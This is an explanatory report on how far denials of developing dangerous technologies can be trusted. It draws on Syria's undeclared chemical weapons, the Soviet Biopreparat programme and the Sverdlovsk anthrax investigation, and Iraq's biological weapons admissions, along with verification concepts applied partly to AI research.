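# How reliable are claims that a dangerous technology is not being developed?

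## What such a claim says and how it can be tested

In April 2017 Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, told the news agency AFP (2017) that "we don't have any chemical weapons". In May 2026, seventeen months after his overthrow, inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at places his government had never reported to them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

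An assurance is a statement that some party is not developing a given technology. Governments, companies and scientists often give assurances about technologies that could do great harm, such as biological and nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An assurance may come from the party under suspicion or from an outside expert or agency. It is false if the development was under way at the time, whether or not the speaker knew, so a person can give a false assurance without lying. Assad's statement was about having weapons rather than developing them, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids developing, producing, stockpiling and using them, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a group of case studies on security agreements.

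### Four meanings of an assurance

Assad told AFP that Syria had no chemical weapons, that it had "never used" its chemical arsenal, and that even if it had such weapons, "we wouldn't use them". These claims are about the present, the past and the future, so they call for different evidence. A claim about everyone, not just Syria, would be even harder to test.

- "We are not doing it now." Inspectors can test this by going to look. The answer goes stale quickly, since a laboratory that stands empty in March can be at work in June.
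- "We never did it." Old paperwork, former employees and chemical residues help more than a tour of today's buildings. In Syria the OPCW has interviewed former chemical weapons experts, received 37 sealed boxes of documents and sampled the contents of buried barrels, which held a chemical warfare agent and a substance that the agent breaks down into.
- "We will not do it." This is a promise, and on the day the speaker makes it there is nothing to inspect. A listener can only ask what would hold the speaker to it. A company that sincerely pledges to stay out of some line of work and enters it five years later has broken a promise, but it did not give a false assurance.
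- "Nobody is doing it." A single counterexample anywhere in the world refutes this. To know that it is true, a speaker would need to know about everyone, including people who take trouble to hide.

People often confuse claims about the present with claims about the past or future. A ministry may truthfully say that it has no programme today, and the public may take that to mean that it never had one and never will.

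### What different speakers can know

The accused party usually knows the most about what it is doing, but it also has the most reason to conceal it, and even its knowledge has gaps. When AFP asked Assad whether a rogue part of his army might have carried out the chemical attack reported in Khan Sheikhun the week before, he replied that the army had no chemical materials and that nobody could send up an aeroplane without authorization. A head of state who says this is vouching for thousands of subordinates, and his statement can be no more reliable than the reports he receives. The same is true of a chief executive who speaks for every team in a company.

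An outside agency knows only what the accused party has shown it and what it has found for itself. People easily lose sight of that limit, as happened after the last shipment of Syria's declared chemicals left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014. The headline of the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *All of Syria’s Chemical Weapons Material Removed* (2014) included the word "all", but the text referred only to *declared* material, 100 per cent of which was now out of the country or destroyed. On the same day the head of the OPCW, Üzümcü (2014), in *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria*, spoke of chemicals "identified for removal" and said that he still hoped to clarify "certain aspects of the Syrian declaration". By 2017 Assad was telling AFP that "the chemical agency announced that Syria is free of any chemical materials". The headline comes close to that claim, but neither text does. Assad,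 who had made the declaration, was treating a certificate about declared stocks as if it covered everything.

Experts who speak for a whole field know the published work and many of the people, and they can often judge well whether a technology is feasible at all. But they may know little more than an attentive outsider about whether a secret laboratory is attempting it, because secret laboratories do not publish their work.

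### True or false, believed or disbelieved

An assurance may be true or false, and its audience may or may not believe it. A true assurance that is believed is the uneventful case. Iraq's denials in 2003 were true but disbelieved. The Soviet biological weapons programme may be a case of a false assurance that was believed. The treaty that outlawed it relied on states to report on themselves, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, rather than the treaty's own procedures, exposed the violation.

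Syria's assurance was false, and the inspectors did not believe it. From 2014 onward, the OPCW could not confirm that the country's declaration was accurate or complete (UN News, 2026). Fernando Arias, who headed the organisation when the bombs came to light, said the find confirmed his staff's judgement since 2014 that the old government had withheld information and "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" them (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). The inspectors gained access to the weapons only after a new government opened sites and handed over documents.

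Both kinds of error cause harm. If others believe a false assurance, those who kept to the limit may face a weapon or capability they chose not to build. The party that gave the assurance gains time and may also escape a penalty. Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 to ward off airstrikes, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and kept the stocks it left out of its declaration.

Disbelieving a true assurance can lead to sanctions or war over a programme that does not exist, or to a race to develop a technology that the rival is not pursuing. It also does slower harm, because when a government admits inspectors, tells the truth and is punished anyway, other governments learn that candour gains them nothing.

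A more suspicious audience will believe fewer liars but disbelieve more honest parties. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Verification is meant to provide that evidence, so that one party can judge, without relying on trust, whether another is keeping to a stated limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for anything that could make one party "justifiably more confident" in another's compliance, including measures that prevent violations instead of revealing them. In either sense, the evidence has to persuade people who distrust each other, and sometimes it doesn't. When the UN Security Council discussed the Syrian find in June 2026, the British delegate called it further proof of deception, while the Russian delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised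 itself".

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Much of what inspectors look for is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Waterworks need chlorine, for example, but an army can fill bombs with it. When the OPCW's governing council ordered Syria in 2020 to declare its remaining chemical weapons, it therefore had to exclude chlorine that Syria intended for lawful purposes. An inspector can weigh a tank of chlorine and test its purity, but neither measurement shows how its owner intends to use it.

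This difficulty is greater in AI research. Scher examines how governments might check a ban on some kinds of AI research, and he lists organisations whose legitimate work resembles the banned work among those that most need monitoring. Under the draft agreement he works from, a company could stop researching better AI models and keep running its existing ones for customers. An inspector who found a hall full of chips and a staff of AI engineers would therefore not have found a violation.

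Inspectors must also decide where to look. A declared site is a facility whose existence and purpose its owner has reported to inspectors. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes two tasks that follow from a declaration. Inspectors check its correctness, meaning that what the state reported is accurate, and its completeness, meaning that the state left nothing out. Showing that nothing exists beyond what a party declared is a problem of completeness.

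Syria's declaration did rather well on correctness but poorly on completeness. By May 2026 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 declared chemical weapons production facilities, and all the declared chemicals shipped out in 2014 had also been destroyed. But Syria had declared only 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the inspectors had information pointing to more than 100 others. Since 2014 they had opened 26 formal questions about the declaration and had closed seven.

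Finding one bomb proves that a stockpile exists, but searching any number of empty warehouses cannot prove that it doesn't, because the weapons may be somewhere inspectors haven't looked. Syria since 2025 shows that the search can be slow even when a government wants inspectors to find what its predecessor hid. The new government told the Security Council that by June 2026 it had hosted 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. But the inspectors, who began their visits in March 2025, had been to just over 20 locations by late May 2026. Worsening security in the region had forced them to leave the country for several weeks that spring, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that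 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found aerial bombs in August. This verification does not show how many other bombs there are.

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem earlier. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should check whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy. The agency's yearly conclusions now distinguish between the two. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material" was in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others its conclusion covered only *declared* material, because it had not finished assessing whether they had anything undeclared. All these states had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The narrower conclusion does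 not imply that a state has undeclared material, nor does it rule that out.

In all these examples the inspectors knew which country to examine, but Scher points out that the main difficulty is sometimes discovering that a project exists. The physical traces of AI development can be very small. He cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind two well-known language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Developers need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and those are easier to notice.

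### Weighing a search that finds nothing

An empty search can still be informative, and a household example shows the quantities that determine how informative it is. A tenant asks a landlord whether a flat has mice, and the landlord says no. Before hearing the answer, the tenant might ask how many flats in the building have had mice. Suppose one in five have. This is the base rate, or how often something is true in comparable cases, before considering any evidence about the case at hand.

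The landlord's word should hardly change the tenant's estimate, because a landlord with mice would be nearly as likely to deny having them as a landlord without them. So the tenant sets traps for a week. Suppose the traps have a four-in-five chance of catching a mouse in that time if there are any, which is their detection probability. For a monitoring system, detection probability is the chance of finding a forbidden programme within a stated time, if there is one.

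Suppose a tenant sets mousetraps and they stay empty. If the flat has mice, there was a one-in-five chance of this happening. If it has none, empty traps were certain. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of one fifth. For a suspected programme, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the programme exists, divided by its probability if the programme does not exist. A ratio far below one is good evidence of absence, a ratio far above one is good evidence of presence, and a ratio near one is evidence of very little. The empty traps give the tenant a fair reason to believe there are no mice, though not certainty. If the tenant had set no traps, the absence of dead mice would not have been evidence either way.

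The ratio can be far more decisive. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey gives a 99 per cent chance that people would have found unicorns by now if there were any, so the failure to find one counts a hundred to one against them. Few weapons inspectors have searched that thoroughly. Even a faultless inspection of the 26 sites that Syria declared would have had little chance of finding a bomb kept elsewhere, so a clean result would have had a ratio close to one on the question of hidden stocks. Finding dual-use equipment can also reveal little. A country without chemical weapons is about as likely to have a tank of chlorine as a country with them, so finding one barely changes the estimate. The same reasoning can be used with numbers to calculate how far an assurance should move a forecast.

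### How the cases were chosen

The cases that follow come from weapons programmes, state surveillance, scientific research and the AI industry. Each has a public assurance on record and enough later evidence to check it against, such as inspectors' findings, official inquiries, leaked files or participants' accounts. OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 are the most recent case, and more evidence about them may yet emerge. The report covers true assurances as fully as false ones, because studying only lies would not show how often denials deserve belief.

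The well-documented cases are still not a random sample of these claims. Exposed lies lead to hearings, memoirs and sometimes trials, but there is usually little to record about a true denial, since a programme that never existed has no defectors. A collection of well-documented cases will therefore contain too many lies, and any count across them will be biased in that direction. There is also an error of unknown size in the other direction, because a lie that nobody has caught looks the same as a true denial.

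## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972 to 1992

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members must also destroy any such weapons they already hold, or convert the material to peaceful use. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty. When it came into force in 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that the country had no biological weapons and was doing nothing the treaty prohibited.

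This was false. The Soviet leadership had ordered a major expansion of its germ weapons work four years earlier, and the programme eventually employed about 65,000 people, according to Smithson in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). Smithson visited 16 of its former sites and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Convention did not set up an inspectorate. Members did not have to list their laboratories, so there were no declared sites to check, and nobody had the authority to look for undeclared ones. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union held a veto there. In 1987 the members added a yearly exchange of information about their biological research, and expanded it in 1991. States write these reports themselves, and their commitment to submit them is political rather than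 legal.

Inspectors would also have faced the dual-use problem, since the fermenters in vaccine plants, dairies and breweries can grow anthrax. Smithson notes that weapons plants have few features that a satellite could pick out, and that peaceful and military work are hardly easier to tell apart inside the building. In Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays on deterring states from such programmes, Tristan Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable arms control for much the same reason. Inspection can still work, as it did in the 1990s when UN inspectors with unusually strong powers uncovered Iraq's biological programme.

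### Biopreparat

The Red Army had worked on germ weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s Soviet commanders had a large nuclear arsenal and thought biological weapons less important. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well connected in the Kremlin, changed their minds with a paper that urged them to apply the newest biotechnology to weapons. In 1971 the leadership issued the classified decree that began the modern programme. A secret council under the Academy of Sciences took charge of the work in 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 another decree created Biopreparat, an industrial association that looked civilian and carried out the council's decisions.

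Part of the cover was genuine, as many Biopreparat plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad. But the Ministry of Defence's 15th Directorate funded and supervised the association and supplied most of its staff. About 30,000 Biopreparat employees worked on weapons. The directorate had roughly 15,000 more people in its own institutes, and another 10,000 or so worked on diseases of crops and livestock under the Ministry of Agriculture. Altogether the programme had 40 to 50 facilities.

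Soviet scientists engineered strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and the armed forces planned to deliver smallpox and plague by long-range missile. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one building held ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each and could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Much of this detail comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992. The CIA and the US Department of Defense thought that he exaggerated how much the country made or could make. But the capacity of Stepnogorsk and other plants astonished Westerners who later visited them, so there is evidence for a very large programme besides Alibek's account.

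### The tainted-meat explanation

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to fall ill with anthrax. This bacterial disease mainly affects grazing animals, but its spores can infect people through the skin, gut or lungs. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

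Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet medical and veterinary journals then attributed it to an outbreak of anthrax among livestock south of the city, saying that people had caught the disease by eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals. American intelligence analysts suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the south of the city. They had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most important informant was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit infection through the gut or skin.

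The Soviet explanation was hard to dismiss from a distance because parts of it were true. Anthrax had been present in the region since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that spring. The public health response also fitted the explanation. Officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat, confiscated meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south, and sent teams to disinfect kitchens. Many of the people who carried out these measures may have believed the explanation. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

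Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had been asking Soviet officials to let in independent scientists. He was an experienced critic of American claims about Soviet weapons, as Wade (1994) recounts in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*. When the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain", Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings full of pollen. He therefore had good reason not to accept the American account of Sverdlovsk without evidence.

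In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and presented their data. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". He and three other scientists who later investigated on site attended these meetings. In their 1994 paper, they recalled that the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case, but that the investigators had wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infections.

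They were right to be cautious, but calling the story "plausible" overstated the evidence for it. Anyone inventing a meat-borne outbreak would supply realistic dates, symptoms and case counts, so the presentation was about as likely whether the story was true or false. Lung tissue and records of where the victims had been could have shown whether the cause was meat or an airborne release, but foreign scientists had access to neither.

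### How Meselson and colleagues located the source

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Without the hospital records, they reconstructed the epidemic from other sources. The Russian government had drawn up a list of 68 dead from KGB files so that it could compensate their families. The researchers compared this list with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and the notes of pathologists who had performed 42 autopsies. Those pathologists had recently published evidence that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been before falling ill.

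The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. Nine of them lived and worked outside the southern part of the city, where most of the cases were, but five of these nine had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April and the reservists went home each evening, which suggested that they were infected during the day that week.

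The researchers then mapped where all 66 patients had probably been during the day. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there. If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, there would be no reason for the patients' workplaces to lie along a straight line.

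Two other sets of records supported the same conclusion. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the laboratory. Weather data from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the line for most of 2 April. Winds from that direction made up less than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill on 4 April, and the first animal deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis came on 5 April. Some papers mentioned slightly earlier sheep losses, including one on 28 March, but the team found no diagnosis for them.

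Meselson and colleagues also checked whether a cloud from Compound 19 would have produced such a pattern. They used a Gaussian plume model, which assumes that concentrations across a drifting cloud follow a bell curve, with the highest along the centre line. The predicted areas of high exposure were long and narrow, like the strip of cases. A Russian newspaper article had objected that if the laboratory was the source, many more people close to it should have fallen ill. The researchers replied that a cloud widens as it weakens, so it passes over more people. In their model, the dose on the centre line fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across the width of the cloud fell by a factor of only four.

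Meselson told reporters that this was "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The study is very strong evidence of where the spores came from, because the interviews, animal deaths and weather records came from separate sources, and a meat-borne outbreak would have had to match all of them by chance.

The study did not show what the laboratory had been doing. To estimate how much anthrax had escaped, the researchers used the share of workers who fell ill at a pipe factory and experiments on monkeys that tested how many spores it takes to kill. The results of these experiments varied so much that the estimates ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. US intelligence had estimated ten kilograms, and Smithson gives about 100 grams, which escaped after staff failed to replace a filter. The difference matters because, as Wade pointed out,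 a gram could conceivably come from a large research experiment, and the Convention permits research. Officials at the laboratory said that they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine in 1979. Wade asked why the Soviet government had gone to such trouble to hide the accident if it was innocent. Lying about the accident was suspicious, but it took insiders to reveal that the country had a weapons programme of 65,000 people.

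### Defection, visits and an admission

US intelligence agencies had identified much of the programme in outline by then. In January 1984 the US government reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the Convention. Other intelligence reports in the 1980s listed at least seven military facilities, named the secret council that oversaw the work, and said that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer pathogens. But not everyone who read these reports was persuaded. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said that they "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence. Many British and American officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

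Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, overturned that assumption when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. He was the first senior figure to defect, 14 years after the Convention came into force.

The Soviet leadership responded by pretending to be open. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a plan to invite British and American experts to facilities that staff had cleaned out. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, specified in a separate document that weapons work should resume once the visitors had gone. Staff memorised cover stories and hid whatever evidence they could move.

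The visits to Soviet facilities began in 1991. The visitors heard that scientists were doing research on smallpox. They saw specialised milling equipment, chambers for testing explosions and aerosols, and buildings protected by earth banks. The containment was far more elaborate than the work their hosts described required, and the visitors concluded that the Soviet account of the plague research was untrue. Large buildings and fixed equipment are harder to explain away than case reports, especially to specialists who know what a vaccine plant needs.

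In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention and promised to end the programme. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief. In September a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said the country had run an offensive programme from 1946 until March 1992.

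Alibek defected the same year, and his testimony also met disbelief. An American army scientist dismissed his account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy", and his listeners began to accept it only after a veteran of the old US weapons programme joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist, said that US intelligence officers first questioned him eight years after he arrived in the country. Pasechnik and Alibek were essential to exposing the programme, but a defector's testimony is useful only if interviewers ask the right questions and can recognise a correct answer.

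### Why the later visits stalled

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to continue the visits, first to non-military sites and then to military ones. Western experts returned in 1993 and 1994. In all, they saw seven research and production facilities, but never the Ministry of Defence's core laboratories. Russia pressed for equal access to British and American installations. The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits lapsed.

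Russian officials had also begun to withdraw what Yeltsin had conceded. In its 1992 declaration under the Convention, Russia said the Soviet programme had never achieved anything of military significance. Its diplomats again blamed tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee doubted that the infection had come from the laboratory. Smithson judges that Britain and the United States did not then apply enough political or economic pressure to close the programme.

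The visits had therefore provided good evidence about seven places and very little about the most important ones, the military laboratories.

The US State Department (2025) concluded that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. In its yearly reports under the Convention, Russia has repeatedly said it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research, and it has never mentioned its Ministry of Defence sites. The department also pointed to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists worked on turning viruses into weapons, and to a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

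These are good reasons for suspicion, but the public evidence does not prove the conclusion. A country modernising its defences against disease might renovate the same buildings. The department says it may provide further information at a higher classification, so outsiders cannot judge the strength of the rest of its case. American agencies were also highly confident in 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons, and they were wrong.

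Besides the filings, Russia has responded with accusations of its own. In May 2026 its ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*. In June the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev said newly published American intelligence documents proved that Ukraine had broken the Convention, as Feshchuk (2026) reported for the state outlet Vesti. Neither accusation addresses the American finding. In 2022 Russia took its allegations about Ukraine to the Security Council, in the only formal complaint any state has made under the Convention, and the Council declined to investigate. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes those allegations as a debunked conspiracy theory.

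### Attempts to add verification

The Convention still has no inspectors. An attempt to negotiate a system of inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Member states have since set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The members held their annual meeting in December 2025, and the working group continued its talks through 2026.

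NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that, after its August session, the group had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations. Delegates had made progress on a body to review scientific developments but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The United States has separately proposed an AI system to monitor compliance. Such a system might find patterns in published research or satellite images, but Smithson argues that the Convention would still need inspections to produce concrete evidence.

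On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the working group that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. The yearly reports remain the members' main routine source of information about one another. More than 110 of the 186 members filed one in 2024, a record, but a dishonest government can easily file one too. In its only report, in 1990, North Korea said that it had nothing relevant to declare, but the US State Department believes that it has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

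### The American renunciation

The United States gave an assurance of its own before the Convention existed. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He allowed defensive research to continue. The armed forces did destroy their stocks, and the offensive programme ended.

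Nixon's decision drew on a CIA assessment that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons. Smithson calls that assessment far off the mark because the Soviets planned to use germs in a total war. But she also writes that Soviet commanders considered the weapons less important in the late 1960s, before Ovchinnikov's paper and the decree of 1971. The assessment may have been partly right when the CIA wrote it but badly out of date within two years.

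Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had taken the announcement for a cover story. Managers of the Soviet programme told their scientists that their work defended the country against an aggressive American effort, and urged them to build stronger weapons than the Americans had. Nixon had offered no inspections to prove his claim, and a defensive laboratory could look much like an offensive one from Moscow. Soviet officials also knew that their own civilian institutes were a front, which must have made it easier to suspect the same of American ones. Alibek said that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no programme.

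Nixon's assurance was not completely true, though he apparently did not know it. In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom, against the president's orders. A milligram or less of shellfish toxin can kill a person. Nathan Gordon, a CIA scientist, testified that he had kept the toxin and had received no instruction to destroy it. Richard Helms, the agency's director at the time, said that he had given the order orally. The stock was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and it does not show that the United States had secretly continued its own.

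### How secrecy allows honest denials

The Soviet programme hid its purpose even from some of its own scientists. Smithson describes four levels of access. New recruits believed that they had taken ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a virus causes disease, and were told not to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories. Scientists at the second level were told that they were working on a secret defence against American weapons. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and received details of particular weapons at the fourth. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute, and only a handful at the top, such as Alibek, could obtain information about the whole programme.

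A scientist at either of the two lower levels could have sincerely told a foreign colleague that the institute was not developing weapons. An official in one of the ministries involved could have done the same, because each ministry kept the secret work in separate offices. A government that wants a convincing denial has an obvious reason to send someone who believes it, but Smithson does not say whether the diplomat who gave the assurance in 1975 knew that it was false, or whether the physicians who travelled to the United States in 1988 did.

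A speaker's honesty is therefore weak evidence unless the speaker would have known about a secret programme. A listener can ask which sites the speaker has visited, who controls the budget, and whether anyone has the authority to refuse the speaker an answer.

This kind of secrecy gives leaders less of an excuse, because somebody has to approve the money. Gorbachev received briefings on the programme, and in the winter of 1987 he approved a five-year plan worth about a billion dollars to develop new agents and build production plants. When he later offered site visits to President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, he knew what his staff were hiding from the visitors.

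## Iraq: false denials before 1995, true ones in 2003

For four years after the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq lied to UN inspectors, telling them it had never had an offensive biological weapons programme. In 2002 and early 2003 it told them that it had destroyed all its banned weapons and was not developing new ones, and this was true of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein ruled the country throughout. American intelligence agencies, which had underestimated his weapons in 1990, greatly overestimated them in 2002.

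### Nuclear work before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, including French uranium already suitable for bombs. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were trying to enrich uranium themselves. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes for years. After he fled to Jordan in 1995, he described them to UN officials in an interview. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq after the war, recorded the interview in its *Note for the File* (1995).

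Kamel said that some of the enrichment research took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where the IAEA inspected declared material. The main centre for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, was at Rashdiyah, on a site that had belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture. Inspectors learned nothing about Rashdiyah from checking the declared uranium. Iraq later admitted building centrifuges but insisted that it had built them at Tuwaitha. Kamel said officials claimed this "to divert attention".

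American intelligence also missed the scale of the work. In its *Case Study* on Iraq, a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that analysts had judged in November 1990 that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The discovery led to stronger nuclear inspection rules and influenced how American analysts assessed Iraq for the next decade.

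### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

The Security Council linked the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament. Iraq declared part of its missile and chemical programmes but not its nuclear or biological weapons programmes. The only biological work it admitted to was some military research on three kinds of bacteria. It said ten people had done this research at one site and had produced ten papers before the work stopped in 1990.

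UNSCOM challenged this with evidence of what Iraq had bought, as it had no captured anthrax bomb. In autumn 1994, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors tried to draw up a balance of all the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. The United Nations (1995) reported the results to the Security Council the following April.

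Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium in 1988. It said this was for hospital laboratories, which use medium to identify infections. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them more than 190 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

Iraq said that somebody had made a mistake with the order, and the inspectors tested that explanation in several ways:

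- Hospitals buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening. This medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
- The order left out the types that hospitals use most. The types it did include were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin.
- The Ministry of Health went on buying its usual small quantities. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the import agency had brought in more than two tonnes of the same types.
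- Iraq had bought more medium in large packages in 1989 and 1990, which made a single mistake hard to believe.

The inspectors found 22 tonnes of the medium in storage, but another 17 were missing. Iraq said that it had sent the missing medium to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. For this to be true, all of it would have had to go to regions where there were riots. No one had resupplied the looted hospitals, although tonnes of the same medium were available. Iraq produced documents to show that the Ministry of Health had received the shipment, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

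Other evidence also suggested a biological weapons programme. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of one to ten thousandths of a millimetre. That size suits weapons but not pesticides, which Iraq said the dryer was for. The plans for Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed plant, showed an animal house with the kind of filters that laboratories use to contain infections. Iraq had also falsified the import papers for a fermenter there.

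A buyer's mistake could explain one or two of these facts, but it was a very poor explanation of all of them. The inspectors concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons. They did not say how much it had made or where any of it was, because a gap in a purchasing record cannot show either.

### The admissions of 1995

In late May 1995 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM that his government would address the biological question if the UN first assured it that the files on Iraq's other weapons were closed. On 1 July Iraq admitted orally that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but it still denied having put them into weapons.

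Within two weeks, this partial admission appeared to have led the Security Council to put off any thought of lifting the oil embargo, according to a US government news service report, *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995). Iraq then threatened to end all cooperation unless the Council made progress on sanctions by 31 August.

On 4 August Iraq gave the inspectors its third biological declaration titled "full, final and complete disclosure". Kamel left Baghdad three days later. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes how the official story then changed. Iraq dropped its ultimatum and blamed Kamel for hiding information from the rest of the leadership. On 17 August it withdrew the new declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three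 days later, an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm that he said was Kamel's. In a locked chicken house there, they found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme.

Iraq now said it had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax. Before the war, American analysts had thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents in total.

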